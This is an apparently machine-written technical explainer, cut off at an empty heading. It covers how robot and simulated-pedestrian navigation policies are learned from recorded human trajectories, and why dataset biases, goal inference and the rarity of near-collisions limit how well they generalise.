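# Why policies learned from recorded human trajectories fail to generalise in crowds

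## What does learning to navigate from recorded walkers involve?

Crowd navigation means moving through a space that other people are also using. Delivery robots on pavements have to do this, as do the simulated pedestrians that architects use to plan stations and evacuation routes. Engineers can write the rules of movement by hand, or they can collect recordings of people walking and have a machine-learning system derive the rules from those. Both methods produce a policy, which is a rule that maps what an agent (a robot or a simulated person) observes to its next action. The action here is usually a velocity, meaning a speed and a direction.

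Recordings are useful because considerate walking is hard to write down as rules. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behaviour to maintain or even improve the experience of people around it. They also note that people often never put the relevant norms into words. This makes reinforcement learning difficult, because the policy learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that somebody has to specify. Kartal, Kilic and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation*, argue that hand-written rewards reduce social behaviour to fixed criteria and so miss patterns that real pedestrians show. Imitating recorded walkers avoids the need to write a reward, though they add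 that its errors accumulate.

In a crowd, several agents, each with its own goal and only a partial view of the scene, choose their velocities at the same moment. In *Human-Inspired Multi-Agent Navigation using Knowledge Distillation* (Xu and Karamouzas, 2021), each agent observes its own velocity, the relative position of its goal, and the relative positions and velocities of neighbours within a fixed radius. It has no access to its neighbours' goals, and the agents do not communicate. After they all move, each faces a new scene that its own last step helped to produce. Whether a step is a good one depends on what the others do at the same moment. When two people meet head-on in a corridor, one can carry straight on if the other steps aside, but if both step towards the same wall, they block each other again.

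### From a path to training examples

A trajectory dataset records people's positions over time. The positions may come from an overhead camera, a depth sensor or a laser scanner, fixed in place or mounted on a moving robot. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025) describes datasets that give each pedestrian a persistent identifier and list that person's coordinates with timestamps. Some datasets add velocities or gaze direction. A bare list of positions contains neither actions nor goals, so researchers have to reconstruct both.

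Xu and Karamouzas estimate velocities by finite differences, subtracting each position from the next and dividing by the time between them. Suppose a recording gives a woman's position every 0.4 seconds, in metres, as (0, 0), (0.52, 0) and (1.02, 0.10). Over the first interval she walked straight ahead at 1.3 metres per second. Over the second she moved forward at 1.25 metres per second and drifted left at 0.25. The usual choice for her goal is her last recorded position, say (8.52, 0). When she is at (0.52, 0), a man 3 metres in front of her is walking towards her at 1.3 metres per second.

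That instant becomes one training pair. The observation is a neighbour 3 metres ahead and closing at 2.6 metres per second, a goal 8 metres ahead, and a current velocity of 1.3 metres per second forward. The action is her next velocity, 1.25 forward and 0.25 to the left. Five minutes of recording with fifteen people in view gives about 11,000 such pairs. They are less varied than 11,000 independent pairs would be, because consecutive pairs from one person are nearly identical and a single encounter can account for dozens of them.

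The conversion also involves judgement. Xu and Karamouzas used people who stood still or sauntered without a clear goal only as neighbours of the other walkers. To stop their network from memorising sparse data, they interpolated between the recorded instants and randomly mirrored and rotated the scenes. As a side effect, the last-position rule places the destination of anyone who walked out of the frame at the edge of the camera's view.

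In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use first-person walking tours, in which the person carrying the camera is the demonstrator. They set the navigation goal as the first point on that person's path at least 15 metres away. They compute each action as the forward speed and turning rate that would carry a robot from one recorded pose to the next.

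### Learning from the demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded stretch of movement used as an example to learn from. Behaviour cloning treats learning from demonstrations as an ordinary prediction problem. A neural network takes in an observation and outputs a velocity, and training reduces the squared difference between that velocity and the recorded one. The method needs no simulator or reward, but it gives the network no examples of anything the walkers did not do, such as recovering from a bad turn. Training also penalises an error that would send the agent into someone's back no more than an equally large error that would send it into empty space.

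Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the walkers were pursuing something, and searches for a reward function under which their recorded paths would be good choices. That function might, for example, weigh progress towards the goal against closeness to other people. A planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the reward to produce behaviour. Researchers hope the reward will also apply in situations nobody recorded, since a person who dislikes brushing past strangers presumably dislikes it in every street.

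In adversarial imitation, the policy acts in a simulator while a second network, a classifier, learns to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. The policy earns reward when the classifier labels its behaviour as recorded. Training alternates between the two networks until, ideally, the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. The standard algorithm is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents it as one of three foundational approaches to imitation, another of which is behaviour cloning. Because the policy acts during training, it encounters the consequences of its own mistakes. However, those consequences are only as realistic as the simulator, and someone has to decide how the simulated people behave.

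### Simulated people

Two hand-written rules are often used for this, and researchers also use them as baselines for learned policies. ORCA, short for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, is geometric. Each agent uses its neighbours' positions and velocities to work out which of its own velocities would soon lead to a collision. It makes half the adjustment needed to avoid that collision, assuming the neighbour will make the other half, and then picks the permitted velocity closest to its preferred one.

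*Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (Helbing and Molnár, 1995) describes a walker as attracted to a destination and repelled by other people and walls, more strongly the closer they are. Friends or shop windows can also attract the walker, and a random term covers irregular behaviour. The forces represent the walker's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, not physical pushes. Even without the extra attractions and the randomness, simulated pedestrians formed lanes on a walkway, and opposing groups passed through a narrow door in alternating bursts.

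Instead of simulating pedestrians with rules, a designer can also replay recorded ones, who follow their recorded paths whatever the learned agent does. Wang and colleagues train their policy this way. The movements are real, but nobody steps aside for the robot. Reactive pedestrians do respond to the agent, but their responses are only as good as the rule, such as ORCA, or learned model that produces them. Some designers combine the two approaches. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) uses ORCA to steer simulated people around one another but makes the robot invisible to them, so that the policy cannot learn to push ahead and rely on others to yield.

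### Scoring a policy

An open-loop test scores predictions against a recording without letting them change what happens next. The usual score is displacement error, the distance in metres between predicted and recorded positions. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives its two common forms, the average over the whole path and the error at its end. Displacement error is easy to compute and reproduce, but it penalises any departure from the recorded path. If the walker passed a pillar on the left, an equally sensible pass on the right scores badly. Finet and colleagues criticise the dominant displacement scores for this reason, and point out that leading prediction models often differ by only a few centimetres.

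In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it observes later. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses typical measures for such tests. Success rate is the share of test runs in which the robot reaches its goal within the time limit, here 50 seconds. Collision rate is the share of runs with at least one collision, and timeout rate is the share in which time runs out first.

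These definitions vary between papers. Xu and Karamouzas calculate success as a share of agents instead of runs. The collision rate in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) includes only collisions with humans, while Wang and colleagues also record collisions with static obstacles. In trajectory prediction, "collision rate" can mean how often two predicted paths come too close, with no robot moving. So a success rate of 90% in one paper and 80% in another may not reflect a difference in skill.

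Good open-loop scores do not guarantee good driving or walking. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier work on cars in which open-loop trajectory scores did not predict closed-loop performance, partly because errors compound and partly because the other vehicles in the test did not react. It also cites a result from the self-driving company Waymo that open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a regular relationship as data and computing power grew within one family of network designs, but this relationship did not hold across different designs. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) reports both kinds of test for navigation on pavements, and in its closed-loop simulations six earlier visual navigation models reached the goal in only 19% to 35% of runs. Closed-loop results deserve more weight in judging how policies behave in crowds.

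### Three meanings of "generalise"

A policy generalises if it works in situations unlike those in its training data. In crowds, this can mean at least three things, and a policy may do one without the others.

The simplest kind of generalisation is to new places, with different streets, layouts and pavement widths. Wang and colleagues test this by training on videos from 12 cities and evaluating on videos from 17 others.

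Even in a familiar square, a robot can face a kind of encounter that no recording of the square contains. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) uses seven simulated scenarios for training and reserves others for testing. In one test scenario, four groups of three people start at the corners of a room and converge on its centre.

The learned policy also has to move among different companions from those in the recordings. Most pedestrian recordings show people walking among other people with no robot present, and people may behave differently around a machine. In a simulation where every agent runs the learned policy, there are no humans, and each copy has to cope with the odd behaviour of the others.

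A policy can come to depend on people making way for the robot, as Yao and colleagues show. They trained one version of their policy among simulated people who avoided the robot, and it succeeded in 99% of runs in that setting. Among people who ignored the robot, it succeeded in about 50% and collided in nearly all the others. A version trained only among people who ignored the robot succeeded in 97% of runs in that setting and almost 100% when people made way. These policies were trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, so the result is not evidence against imitation, but recordings of people who routinely make way for one another could plausibly encourage the same dependence.

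### The claim

Xu and Karamouzas argued in 2021 that imitation methods that only copy demonstrations "cannot scale well to the multi-agent navigation domain" because that domain is open-ended. They also doubted inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL, because these methods typically assume that the demonstrations are reliable and representative. In their view, pedestrian datasets contain a limited number of interactions, which may not show what the same person would do in a different setting. They added that the datasets cannot capture the open-endedness of human decisions, because a person could take several different paths through one setting but the recording contains only the path that person took.

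More recording should ease the shortage of interactions, at least for encounters that happen often enough to film. It is less clear that it would solve the other problem, since nobody can repeat the same moment with the same person. The recordings may still be useful despite both problems. Xu and Karamouzas themselves used a cloned policy to shape the reward for reinforcement learning. Later sections examine both parts of the claim, and whether the trouble comes more from copying the recordings than from the recordings themselves.

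## What do pedestrian datasets record, and what skews them?

The main benchmark for predicting how people walk combines two collections, ETH (2009) and UCY (2007), and contains less than an hour of video. It covers five scenes: a university entrance, the street outside a hotel, two views of a city street and a crowded campus. Annotators marked each person's position by hand in video from elevated cameras, and the standard version gives one position every 0.4 seconds. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,950 people in the benchmark, while *OpenTraj* (Amirian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports 2,206. According to Finet and colleagues, researchers cited it more often than any other such dataset between 2020 and 2025.

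Other datasets cover more time or use different sensors. Stanford Drone comes from a drone hovering over a university campus and includes cyclists, skateboarders and cars as well as pedestrians. The ATC dataset comes from range sensors in a shopping mall. JRDB uses sensors mounted on a robot that a person steers through public places. *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022) also includes the joystick commands of four people who steered a legged robot and a wheeled one around the University of Texas at Austin. Researchers therefore don't have to reconstruct the actions from positions, but the drivers demonstrate how to steer a robot, which may differ from how they walk.

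Several recent datasets put a robot among the pedestrians. For *PeRoI*, Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025) filmed two outdoor sites with no robot, a parked robot or a moving one. For *Bi3*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in Michigan and Toulouse in which two people carried blocks between workstations while a robot repeatedly crossed their paths. For *ACME*, Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) pooled recordings from eight teams in five countries. As of July 2026, they had shared the data only with reviewers but planned to publish it. *Avalanches of choice* (2025) reports about 30 million paths recorded over three years on one railway platform in Eindhoven, far more than any of these datasets contains.

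| Dataset | Place | Sensor and samples per second (Hz) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH and UCY | Five outdoor scenes | Elevated cameras, 2.5 Hz in the standard version | 55 minutes, about 2,000 people |
| Stanford Drone | Eight scenes on one campus | Drone camera | 5 hours, about 19,000 moving agents |
| ATC | One shopping mall | 49 range sensors | 92 days |
| JRDB | Indoor and outdoor public places | Cameras and laser scanners on a robot, 7.5 Hz | 64 minutes |
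| SCAND | One campus | Laser scanner (10 Hz) and cameras (5 to 20 Hz) on two robots | 8.7 hours, 138 drives |
| PeRoI | Two outdoor sites | Overhead camera, 15 Hz | 142 hours, 18,669 paths |
| Bi3 | Two laboratories | Motion capture, 120 Hz | 10.5 hours, 74 people |
| ACME | Eight sites in five countries | Overhead cameras at seven sites, 10 Hz | 43.5 hours, about 72,000 paths, plus 29 hours of robot driving |
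| Eindhoven | One station platform | 22 overhead depth sensors, 10 Hz | Three years, about 30 million paths |

### Site and layout

Researchers often record pedestrians on university campuses. All of Stanford Drone and SCAND comes from campuses, as do two of the five ETH and UCY scenes and seven of the eight ACME sites. These places are rarely packed. Amirian and colleagues found fewer than 0.1 people per square metre of recorded area in most datasets, and fewer than 0.02 in two of the Stanford Drone scenes. People bunch together, so their neighbours are closer than those averages suggest. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses training data from Lyon's 2022 Festival of Lights, where the density ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 people per square metre. If a policy learns by imitating campus walkers, its training data contains almost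 no examples of people shuffling through a crowd like that, and it may wait for gaps that never open.

Walking speed also depends on the site. Marpally and colleagues found that people walked faster at their sites in Bonn and Singapore, where much of the recording took place outdoors, than in a Japanese science museum, where visitors slowed down to look at the exhibits. A policy cloned from the museum data would move too slowly on a commuter route. Where one site had both open areas and corridors, speeds in the two were similar. But clearance varied with layout, and people tolerated less space at their sides in corridors than in the open. A policy that learned its clearances on a plaza could therefore treat an ordinary corridor as impassable.

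Layout also determines which way people walk, and Schöller and colleagues showed how badly that can mislead a network.

### The Hotel scene

The predictors were trained on four of the five ETH and UCY scenes and tested on the remaining one, with each scene serving as the test in turn. Each predictor received eight positions, covering 3.2 seconds, and predicted the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds. The simplest method in the comparison was a constant-velocity model, which needs no training and repeats the person's last step twelve times.

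Averaged over the five scenes, the constant velocity model was off by 0.39 metres. Two state-of-the-art networks, RED and SR-LSTM, were off by 0.44 and 0.45. A standard recurrent network, which reads positions one at a time and carries a memory forward, was off by 0.99. Most of that error came from the Hotel scene, where the recurrent network averaged 2.91 metres and constant velocity averaged 0.27. Over the other four scenes, the recurrent network averaged about 0.51 and constant velocity about 0.42. By the end of the Hotel predictions, the recurrent network was off by 6.07 metres, roughly the distance a person walks in 4.8 seconds at a normal pace.

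A plot of the paths suggested why. In the Hotel scene most people walk up and down the image, while in the other scenes most walk across it. The networks had no map, but their inputs were absolute coordinates, so they could learn which way people tend to walk in each part of the image, or simply that people move sideways.

The researchers tested this explanation on two other networks, RED and a small feed-forward network, because their training was more stable. With absolute positions as inputs, both had an average error of 1.59 metres on Hotel. Using steps from one position to the next instead cut the error to 0.45 metres. Also rotating each training path by a random angle cut it to 0.30 metres, close to the constant-velocity result. They rotated each path only once, so the training set stayed the same size and the improvement cannot have come from extra examples.

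They did not repeat these tests on the recurrent network that had scored 2.91. That network also fed each prediction back in as the next input, and they suspected that this had let errors build up. The 2.91 therefore probably reflects both the build-up of errors and the street layout, so the fall from 1.59 to 0.30 is the better measure of the layout's effect.

A policy would make the equivalent mistake if it drifted along the axis of the training street when its goal lay across it. Placing goals and neighbours relative to the agent, as described in the previous section, prevents only the crudest form of this, since relative inputs alone left the Hotel error at 0.45. A network can still learn turns and curves that were typical of one site.

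Another test examined how much the networks relied on past movement. The latest step accounted for 68% of the influence on the feed-forward network's prediction and 80% on RED's. Cutting the history to that single step made almost no difference to accuracy. The feed-forward network's average error went from 0.42 to 0.41 metres, and RED's went from 0.41 to 0.40 metres.

In the other test, Schöller and colleagues gave the networks the recent paths of the twelve nearest people, and the errors rose to 0.47 and 0.45 metres. They then supplied the neighbours' true future positions, which no real predictor could know. The error was 0.44 metres for both networks, no better than without neighbours. They concluded that interactions are either too complex to predict or too weak, on average, to matter for these scores.

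The second possibility is a problem for learning navigation from such data. A constant-velocity agent would walk straight into a person standing in its way, yet it beat networks designed to account for other people. In most of these recorded paths no one visibly avoids anyone, so training on them does little to teach a network to use information about its neighbours. Neighbours may still affect how people walk, because an average over thousands of uneventful seconds can hide the few in which avoidance was essential.

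### What later predictors have changed

Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on the same benchmark and found constant velocity a good approximation in most cases. They argued, however, that a predictor needs more information to reproduce common behaviour. Newer networks are more accurate. Researchers usually score them on the best of 20 guesses, which gives lower errors than a single prediction. Under that rule, Schöller and colleagues' constant-velocity model had an average error of 0.28 metres with random variation added to its direction. MoFlow, a network from 2025, had an average error of 0.21 metres in Marpally and colleagues' tests.

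Small differences in error between papers deserve little weight. An early paper on an automated search for prediction rules, *TrajEvo* (2025), reports an error of 1.01 metres for the plain constant-velocity model at the ETH university entrance, while Schöller and colleagues found 0.58 metres for the same model there. The ranking of methods is more reliable. A later paper of the same name (2025) ranks constant velocity with random variation second among hand-written and automatically discovered rules, and places specialised networks such as MoFlow above all of these rules.

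The improvement only partly carries over to new places. Marpally and colleagues trained five predictors on ETH and UCY and tested them on ACME. The best-of-20 error of one predictor, MoFlow, rose from 0.21 to 0.31 metres, and to 0.54 metres when they counted only people who were moving. The 0.54 figure somewhat overstates the drop in performance, because the ETH and UCY score included people standing still, who are easy to predict. All five predictors did worse on ACME, whether or not people standing still were counted there.

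*Adaptive Human Trajectory Prediction via Latent Corridors* (2023) reports a similar result on public webcam footage. A learned predictor with no information about the scene had an average error about a quarter higher than a constant-velocity predictor, while one given scene information did better than both. This fits Schöller and colleagues' suggestion that researchers pay more attention to the environment.

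### Countries, people and hours

Marpally and colleagues also compared countries. For every pair of moving people who came within 4 metres of each other, they found the moment when the two were closest and noted whether each had the other on their left or right. In Germany and the United States, people mostly passed on the right. In Japan and Singapore, they tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, though this tendency was weaker in narrow corridors. In open areas, people kept much the same distance in front of them across countries.

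A policy that learned to step right in Bonn would step towards the oncoming person in a country where people step left. Karnan and colleagues warn of this regional bias in SCAND. Mirroring scenes at random during training, as Xu and Karamouzas did, removes the bias but leaves the policy without a preferred side, even in places where everyone else has one. Someone who knows that the local custom is to step left could instead mirror every scene from a right-hand crowd.

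Other comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Stratton and colleagues found that their robot in Toulouse kept further from people, moved faster and took less direct routes than their robot in Michigan. But the Toulouse robot weighed 227 kilograms and the Michigan robot 24.5, and they say their design cannot separate the effect of culture from that of the robot. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) reports that existing predictors do much worse on its recordings than on earlier datasets, but those recordings differ in lighting, obstructed views and interactions with vehicles all at once.

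Campus recordings also over-represent young adults. Most people in PeRoI and SCAND were students and staff. A policy trained on them may steer a robot as if everyone will notice it early and step aside quickly, which is dangerous around a toddler or someone with a walking frame. For privacy reasons, Agrawal and colleagues did not collect precise ages for PeRoI, so its users cannot correct for this by giving older walkers more weight.

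A dataset recorded with a robot present may still contain little data on how people respond to robots. In JRDB, Agrawal and colleagues judged that the robot had influenced only 28 of 1,786 pedestrian paths. In their own recordings, 26% to 34% of the people who encountered a robot avoided it, depending on the robot model, and 2% to 8% approached it.

Researchers tend to record when places are busy. Karnan and colleagues drove at peak hours and on two football game days, Agrawal and colleagues filmed during peak working hours, and the ACME teams chose times that would bring the most encounters. Busy periods are a sensible choice for collecting interactions, but a policy might learn to follow a stream of people that isn't there in the evening. Pedestrian traffic on the Eindhoven platform follows the train timetable. *The multi-fractal nature of pedestrian arrival times* (2026) covers more than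 23 million people passing a line at the platform's entrance, and those leaving come in clusters after each train. These studies do not compare the same place at busy and quiet hours, so the size of this bias is unknown.

### From video to training examples

Software finds each person in the image, and a formula then converts pixels into metres on the ground. Both steps introduce errors. To calibrate the conversion, several ACME teams laid a poster-sized marker on the ground, a method that Marpally and colleagues call a compromise. They dropped positions more than 25 metres from the marker along either axis because the estimates there were poor. If a faulty conversion shrinks distances by a tenth, a metre of real clearance is recorded as 0.9 metres, and a policy that learns from the data will pass people too closely.

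Random errors affect the actions more than the positions, because velocities are calculated by subtracting one position from the next. A 5-centimetre error in one position shifts the estimated velocity by about 0.13 metres per second when samples are 0.4 seconds apart, and by 0.75 metres per second at 15 samples a second. Smoothing the path reduces this jitter, but heavier smoothing also distorts the path, as Marpally and colleagues note. A sudden sidestep becomes a gentle curve, and a policy that copies the curve will start its own sidesteps too slowly. *Dense Crowd Dynamics and Pedestrian Trajectories* (2024) provides unsmoothed positions, so users can decide how much to smooth them.

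Selecting which paths to keep can also skew a dataset. Agrawal and colleagues removed paths shorter than 3.5 metres, along with those of people who exceeded 2.7 metres per second, lingered or walked in circles, because they considered such movement not to be directed at a goal. The remaining speeds fell in a narrow range around 1.5 metres per second, whereas the median in JRDB was 0.25. They attribute the difference to places that encourage continuous walking, but their filter must also explain part of it.

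A rule like this can remove a large share of what people do. Amirian and colleagues split each dataset into 4.8-second segments and found that the person was moving in 96% of segments from the UCY campus scene, 66% from the Hotel scene and only 41% from a café on the Stanford campus. If a researcher drops the people standing outside that café, the network learns from walkers who appear to swerve around nothing. If the standing people are kept as obstacles but not used as demonstrators, the network gets no examples of waiting.

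Two studies of the Eindhoven platform selected opposite groups of people. *Understanding complex crowd dynamics with generative neural simulators* (2024) simulates people who walked at least 15 metres towards the exit and treats everyone else as a fixed input. *Modeling inhomogeneous spatial point configurations with applications to replicated patterns* (2026) keeps the people who were waiting. A model built on either selection would give a skewed picture of the platform.

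Most pedestrian datasets don't record where people were heading. In the comparison of 16 datasets by Stratton and colleagues, only the four from laboratories do. For the rest, researchers have to infer each person's goal, usually from where the path ends. Suppose a man sets off for the library, sees a robot, walks over to look at it and leaves the frame on that side. In the training data, his goal from the start will be a point beyond the robot. Agrawal and colleagues describe a milder case, in which people approached the robot and then resumed their route. If the final position is used as the goal, the detour looks like part of the normal walk there, and a policy may learn to make detours of its own.

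SCAND had only four demonstrators, two of whom helped write the paper. Karnan and colleagues trained a network to tell two drivers apart on the same campus road from ten seconds of sensor readings and joystick commands. It was right 74.48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They take this as evidence that there is more than one acceptable way to drive. It could equally mean that a cloned policy will copy the speeds and clearances of particular people. However, the test set contained only four drives, and the network's input included laser scans of the surroundings, so it may have used features of the particular drive as well as the driver's behaviour.

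The driver's presence can also change how pedestrians behave. In SCAND, the driver walked about two metres behind the robot. At the two Japanese ACME sites, the operators held on to a suitcase-shaped robot, and Marpally and colleagues concluded that people were responding mainly to the human. A policy trained on such drives may depend on courtesy that people were showing to the operator.

### Which of these biases would more recording reduce?

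More recording at the same sites helps with anything that varies there from one hour to the next. Random tracking errors partly average out, a few people's quirks have less influence, and rare events eventually appear. Recording overnight would capture the quiet hours. SCAND would depend less on its four drivers if forty people drove the same routes.

Recording for longer does little about the things that stay fixed at a site. After three years of recording, the Eindhoven data still cover one platform of about 1,400 square metres, with its exits in the same places and its passengers following Dutch habits. Another thousand hours of footage from the four ETH and UCY scenes other than Hotel would still have shown people walking mostly across the picture, so the error on Hotel would probably have remained. Randomly rotating the trajectories nearly eliminated that error without new footage, because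 a walk looks much the same in any compass direction. No similar transformation can turn recordings of students into recordings of pensioners.

To counter those biases, researchers need recordings from different places. When Agrawal and colleagues added PeRoI to the training data for one predictor, its average best-of-20 error on the ETH and UCY scenes fell from 0.20 to 0.17 metres. But if a robot will only ever work in one building, that building's peculiarities are worth learning. In the webcam study, further training on each scene cut the scene-aware predictor's error by another 8%.

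Collecting more data, or more varied data, does not fix the problems caused by selection rules and guessed goals. If the software deletes everyone who lingers, it will delete them in every new city too. Restoring them requires going back to the original tracks, if someone kept those.

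## Which encounters between people are missing from the recordings?

Coverage is how many of the kinds of situation a policy will face appear in its training data. In a crowd, the hardest of these are encounters, in which people have to adjust to one another. A dataset can contain many paths but very few kinds of encounter. For example, recordings of a thousand people each walking alone down the same pavement would contain no encounters.

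The number of interactions in a dataset is only a weak guide to how varied they are. *Recurrent Aligned Network for Generalized Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2024) reports more than 11,000 pedestrian paths in Stanford Drone and more than 185,000 interactions between pedestrians, or about 17 per path. Those interactions could all be different, or they could be small variations on the same easy pass on a wide path. The count can't show which, though repetition is likely because some of the scenes are sparse.

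### Measuring an encounter

In *OpenTraj*, Amirian and colleagues compared the common datasets on several finer measures. One is path efficiency, the straight-line distance between the ends of a path segment divided by the distance the person walked, so a straight walk scores 100%.

Two other measures are calculated by assuming that both people keep their present velocities. If the neighbour's position and velocity relative to the walker are p and v, the neighbour's relative position after t seconds will be p + vt. The distance of closest approach is the smallest length of p + vt for t ≥ 0. Time to collision is the first t at which the length of p + vt equals the sum of the two people's body radii, and it is undefined if they will miss each other.

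The man from the first section is 3 metres ahead of the woman and closing at 2.6 metres per second. If he is directly in her path and each body is a disc with a radius of 0.25 metres, their distance of closest approach is zero and they will touch in (3 − 0.5) / 2.6 seconds, or just under one second. If his path runs 0.8 metres to the side of hers, the distance of closest approach is 0.8 metres and they will not collide, so the time to collision is undefined.

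Local density gives more weight to people close to a given point, so it detects a tight group of people in an otherwise empty square. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the rest of a person's path is once the start is known. It is low when people keep moving as they started.

Amirian and colleagues found path efficiencies mostly above 90%. They also found generally low "interaction energy", a measure calculated from time to collision that rises steeply as a collision gets closer. They noted that by mid-2020 linear predictors, such as the constant-velocity model, reached 94% of the best model's accuracy on TrajNet, a benchmark that pools several datasets.

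The efficiency figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who covers 6 metres and swerves half a metre around a stranger halfway still scores about 99%. The swerve would have to be nearly 1.5 metres to lower the score to 90%, so efficiencies above 90% are compatible with a lot of ordinary avoidance. The low interaction energies are stronger evidence, because they mean that most recorded people were not about to walk into anyone.

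### Sorting the paths

*Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (2020) introduced TrajNet++, a successor benchmark that sorts scenes by what one chosen pedestrian does in them. A scene is static if that person travels less than 1 metre. It is linear if a Kalman filter, which estimates a steady motion from noisy positions and extends it, predicts the person's final position to within 0.5 metres. Any remaining scene counts as interacting if it meets at least one of several rules. The broadest rule requires only that, at some moment, a neighbour is within 5 metres of the person and within 15 degrees of straight ahead. Narrower rules cover people who follow a leader, face someone head-on or walk beside a companion.

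Density affects how often such rules apply. Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux (2023) report in *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* that most real-world datasets have densities between 0.1 and 0.4 people per square metre. The five ETH and UCY scenes average 0.13 to 0.38 and never exceed about 0.5. The densities in the table come from their paper, and the shares come from the TrajNet++ counts.

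| Scenes | People per square metre (average) | Static | Linear | Interacting | Other non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH university entrance | 0.14 | 1% | 20% | 56% | 23% |
| Hotel | 0.13 | 6% | 40% | 48% | 7% |
| City street, first view | 0.21 | 0% | 18% | 53% | 28% |
| City street, second view | 0.27 | 5% | 25% | 53% | 17% |
| UCY campus | 0.38 | 1% | 10% | 83% | 6% |
| All real training scenes in TrajNet++ | – | 1% | 16% | 78% | 5% |

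The 78% figure describes scenes selected for a benchmark, whose designers sampled mainly for interaction and removed static scenes, so it does not show that the raw recordings are eventful. About 94% of the real training scenes also come from one collection, recorded in busy train stations.

The labels are also imprecise. A man who steps around a puddle while a stranger walks 4 metres ahead of him counts as interacting. The published head-on rule has no distance limit. Conversely, a woman who shifts 30 centimetres to avoid an oncoming cyclist can count as linear because she ends up within half a metre of the straight-line prediction. The shares are useful for comparing scenes, although a denser scene is more likely to have someone ahead by chance.

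### Why near-collisions are rare

Competent walkers deal with a possible collision early. Someone who sees an oncoming pedestrian 8 metres away can drift slightly to one side and never has to jump out of the way. The recording then contains the drift and the comfortable pass, but almost nothing about what to do when two people are half a second from colliding. This selection effect is stronger when the recorded walkers are more skilled, because they get into fewer emergencies.

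*Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions* (2014) measured the effect. For each time to collision τ, the study compared how often pairs of pedestrians had that value with how often they would have had it if they had ignored each other. The ratio, g, can be written as

g(τ) = exp(−E(τ) / E₀)

where E is the interaction energy and E₀ a constant that depends on the scene. The energy turned out to be proportional to 1/τ². Halving the time to collision therefore multiplies the energy by four, which raises g to its fourth power.

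Suppose that in some scene people are two seconds from a collision half as often as chance would predict. Under the law, the ratio would fall to 0.5⁴, or about 6%, at one second and to about 1 in 65,000 at half a second. The last figure is only a rough guide to how quickly examples become rare as a collision gets closer, because the law may not hold at such short times and some apparent near-collisions in real data are tracking errors.

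Near-collisions are rare in the recordings, so a cloned policy that drifts into someone's path has the fewest examples to draw on when they matter most. More hours of recording would capture more near-collisions, but they would still make up the same small share of the data. They would also come from human lapses, such as two people looking at their phones, while a robot may nearly collide with someone for other reasons.

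The shortage of situations that people avoid is still informative, and the power law was derived from it. Behaviour cloning learns only from the instants in the recording, so it has no direct way to use this information.

### Counting the configurations

The number of possible encounters grows quickly with the number of neighbours. Suppose, roughly, that a neighbour can be in one of 8 directions and at one of 3 distances, with one of 8 headings and one of 3 speeds. That gives 8 × 3 × 8 × 3 = 576 configurations. Three neighbours give 576³, or about 191 million, which falls to about 32 million if it doesn't matter which neighbour is which. This count ignores walls and the walker's own speed and goal.

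Finet and colleagues report that ETH and UCY show about 15 people at a time on average. At 2.5 positions per person per second, 55 minutes of recording yields about 120,000 training pairs. Even if every pair were different, they would cover fewer than one in 250 of the configurations. The 30 million paths from the Eindhoven platform contain far more training pairs than there are configurations, but the extra pairs mostly repeat what happens on that platform.

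A policy may not need an example of every configuration. Mirroring each scene roughly halves the number needed, but erases any local custom about which side to pass on. Many configurations include neighbours who are walking away and can usually be ignored. A policy should respond to a neighbour at 3.2 metres in nearly the same way as to one at 3 metres, so a network can interpolate between its examples. And if the neighbours' effects add up, as they do in the social force model, a policy can learn the 576 single-neighbour cases and combine them.

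Good evidence supports this reply. The same 1/τ² relationship fitted both a sparse outdoor dataset and a dense one recorded at a bottleneck, which suggests that a single variable summarises many encounters that look different. In *Dimensionless Numbers Reveal Distinct Regimes in the Structure and Dynamics*, Cordes, Schadschneider and Nicolas (2023) started with people who ignore one another and added interactions as small corrections. Their simulations worked well where they expected this approximation to hold.

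In *Quantifying the Complexity of Standard Benchmarking Datasets for Long-Term Human Trajectory Prediction* (2020), Hug, Becker and colleagues rotated and rescaled recorded paths to line them up, then grouped them around a few typical shapes. In one example the shapes were steady walking, curving, speeding up and slowing down. This result seems to support the reply too, but it is less relevant. It shows that people's movements are simple to describe, but the method analyses each path without considering the people nearby, so it does not show that choosing among those movements is simple. Knowing that people sometimes slow down is little help in deciding whether to slow down for a particular person.

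### Where smooth generalisation fails

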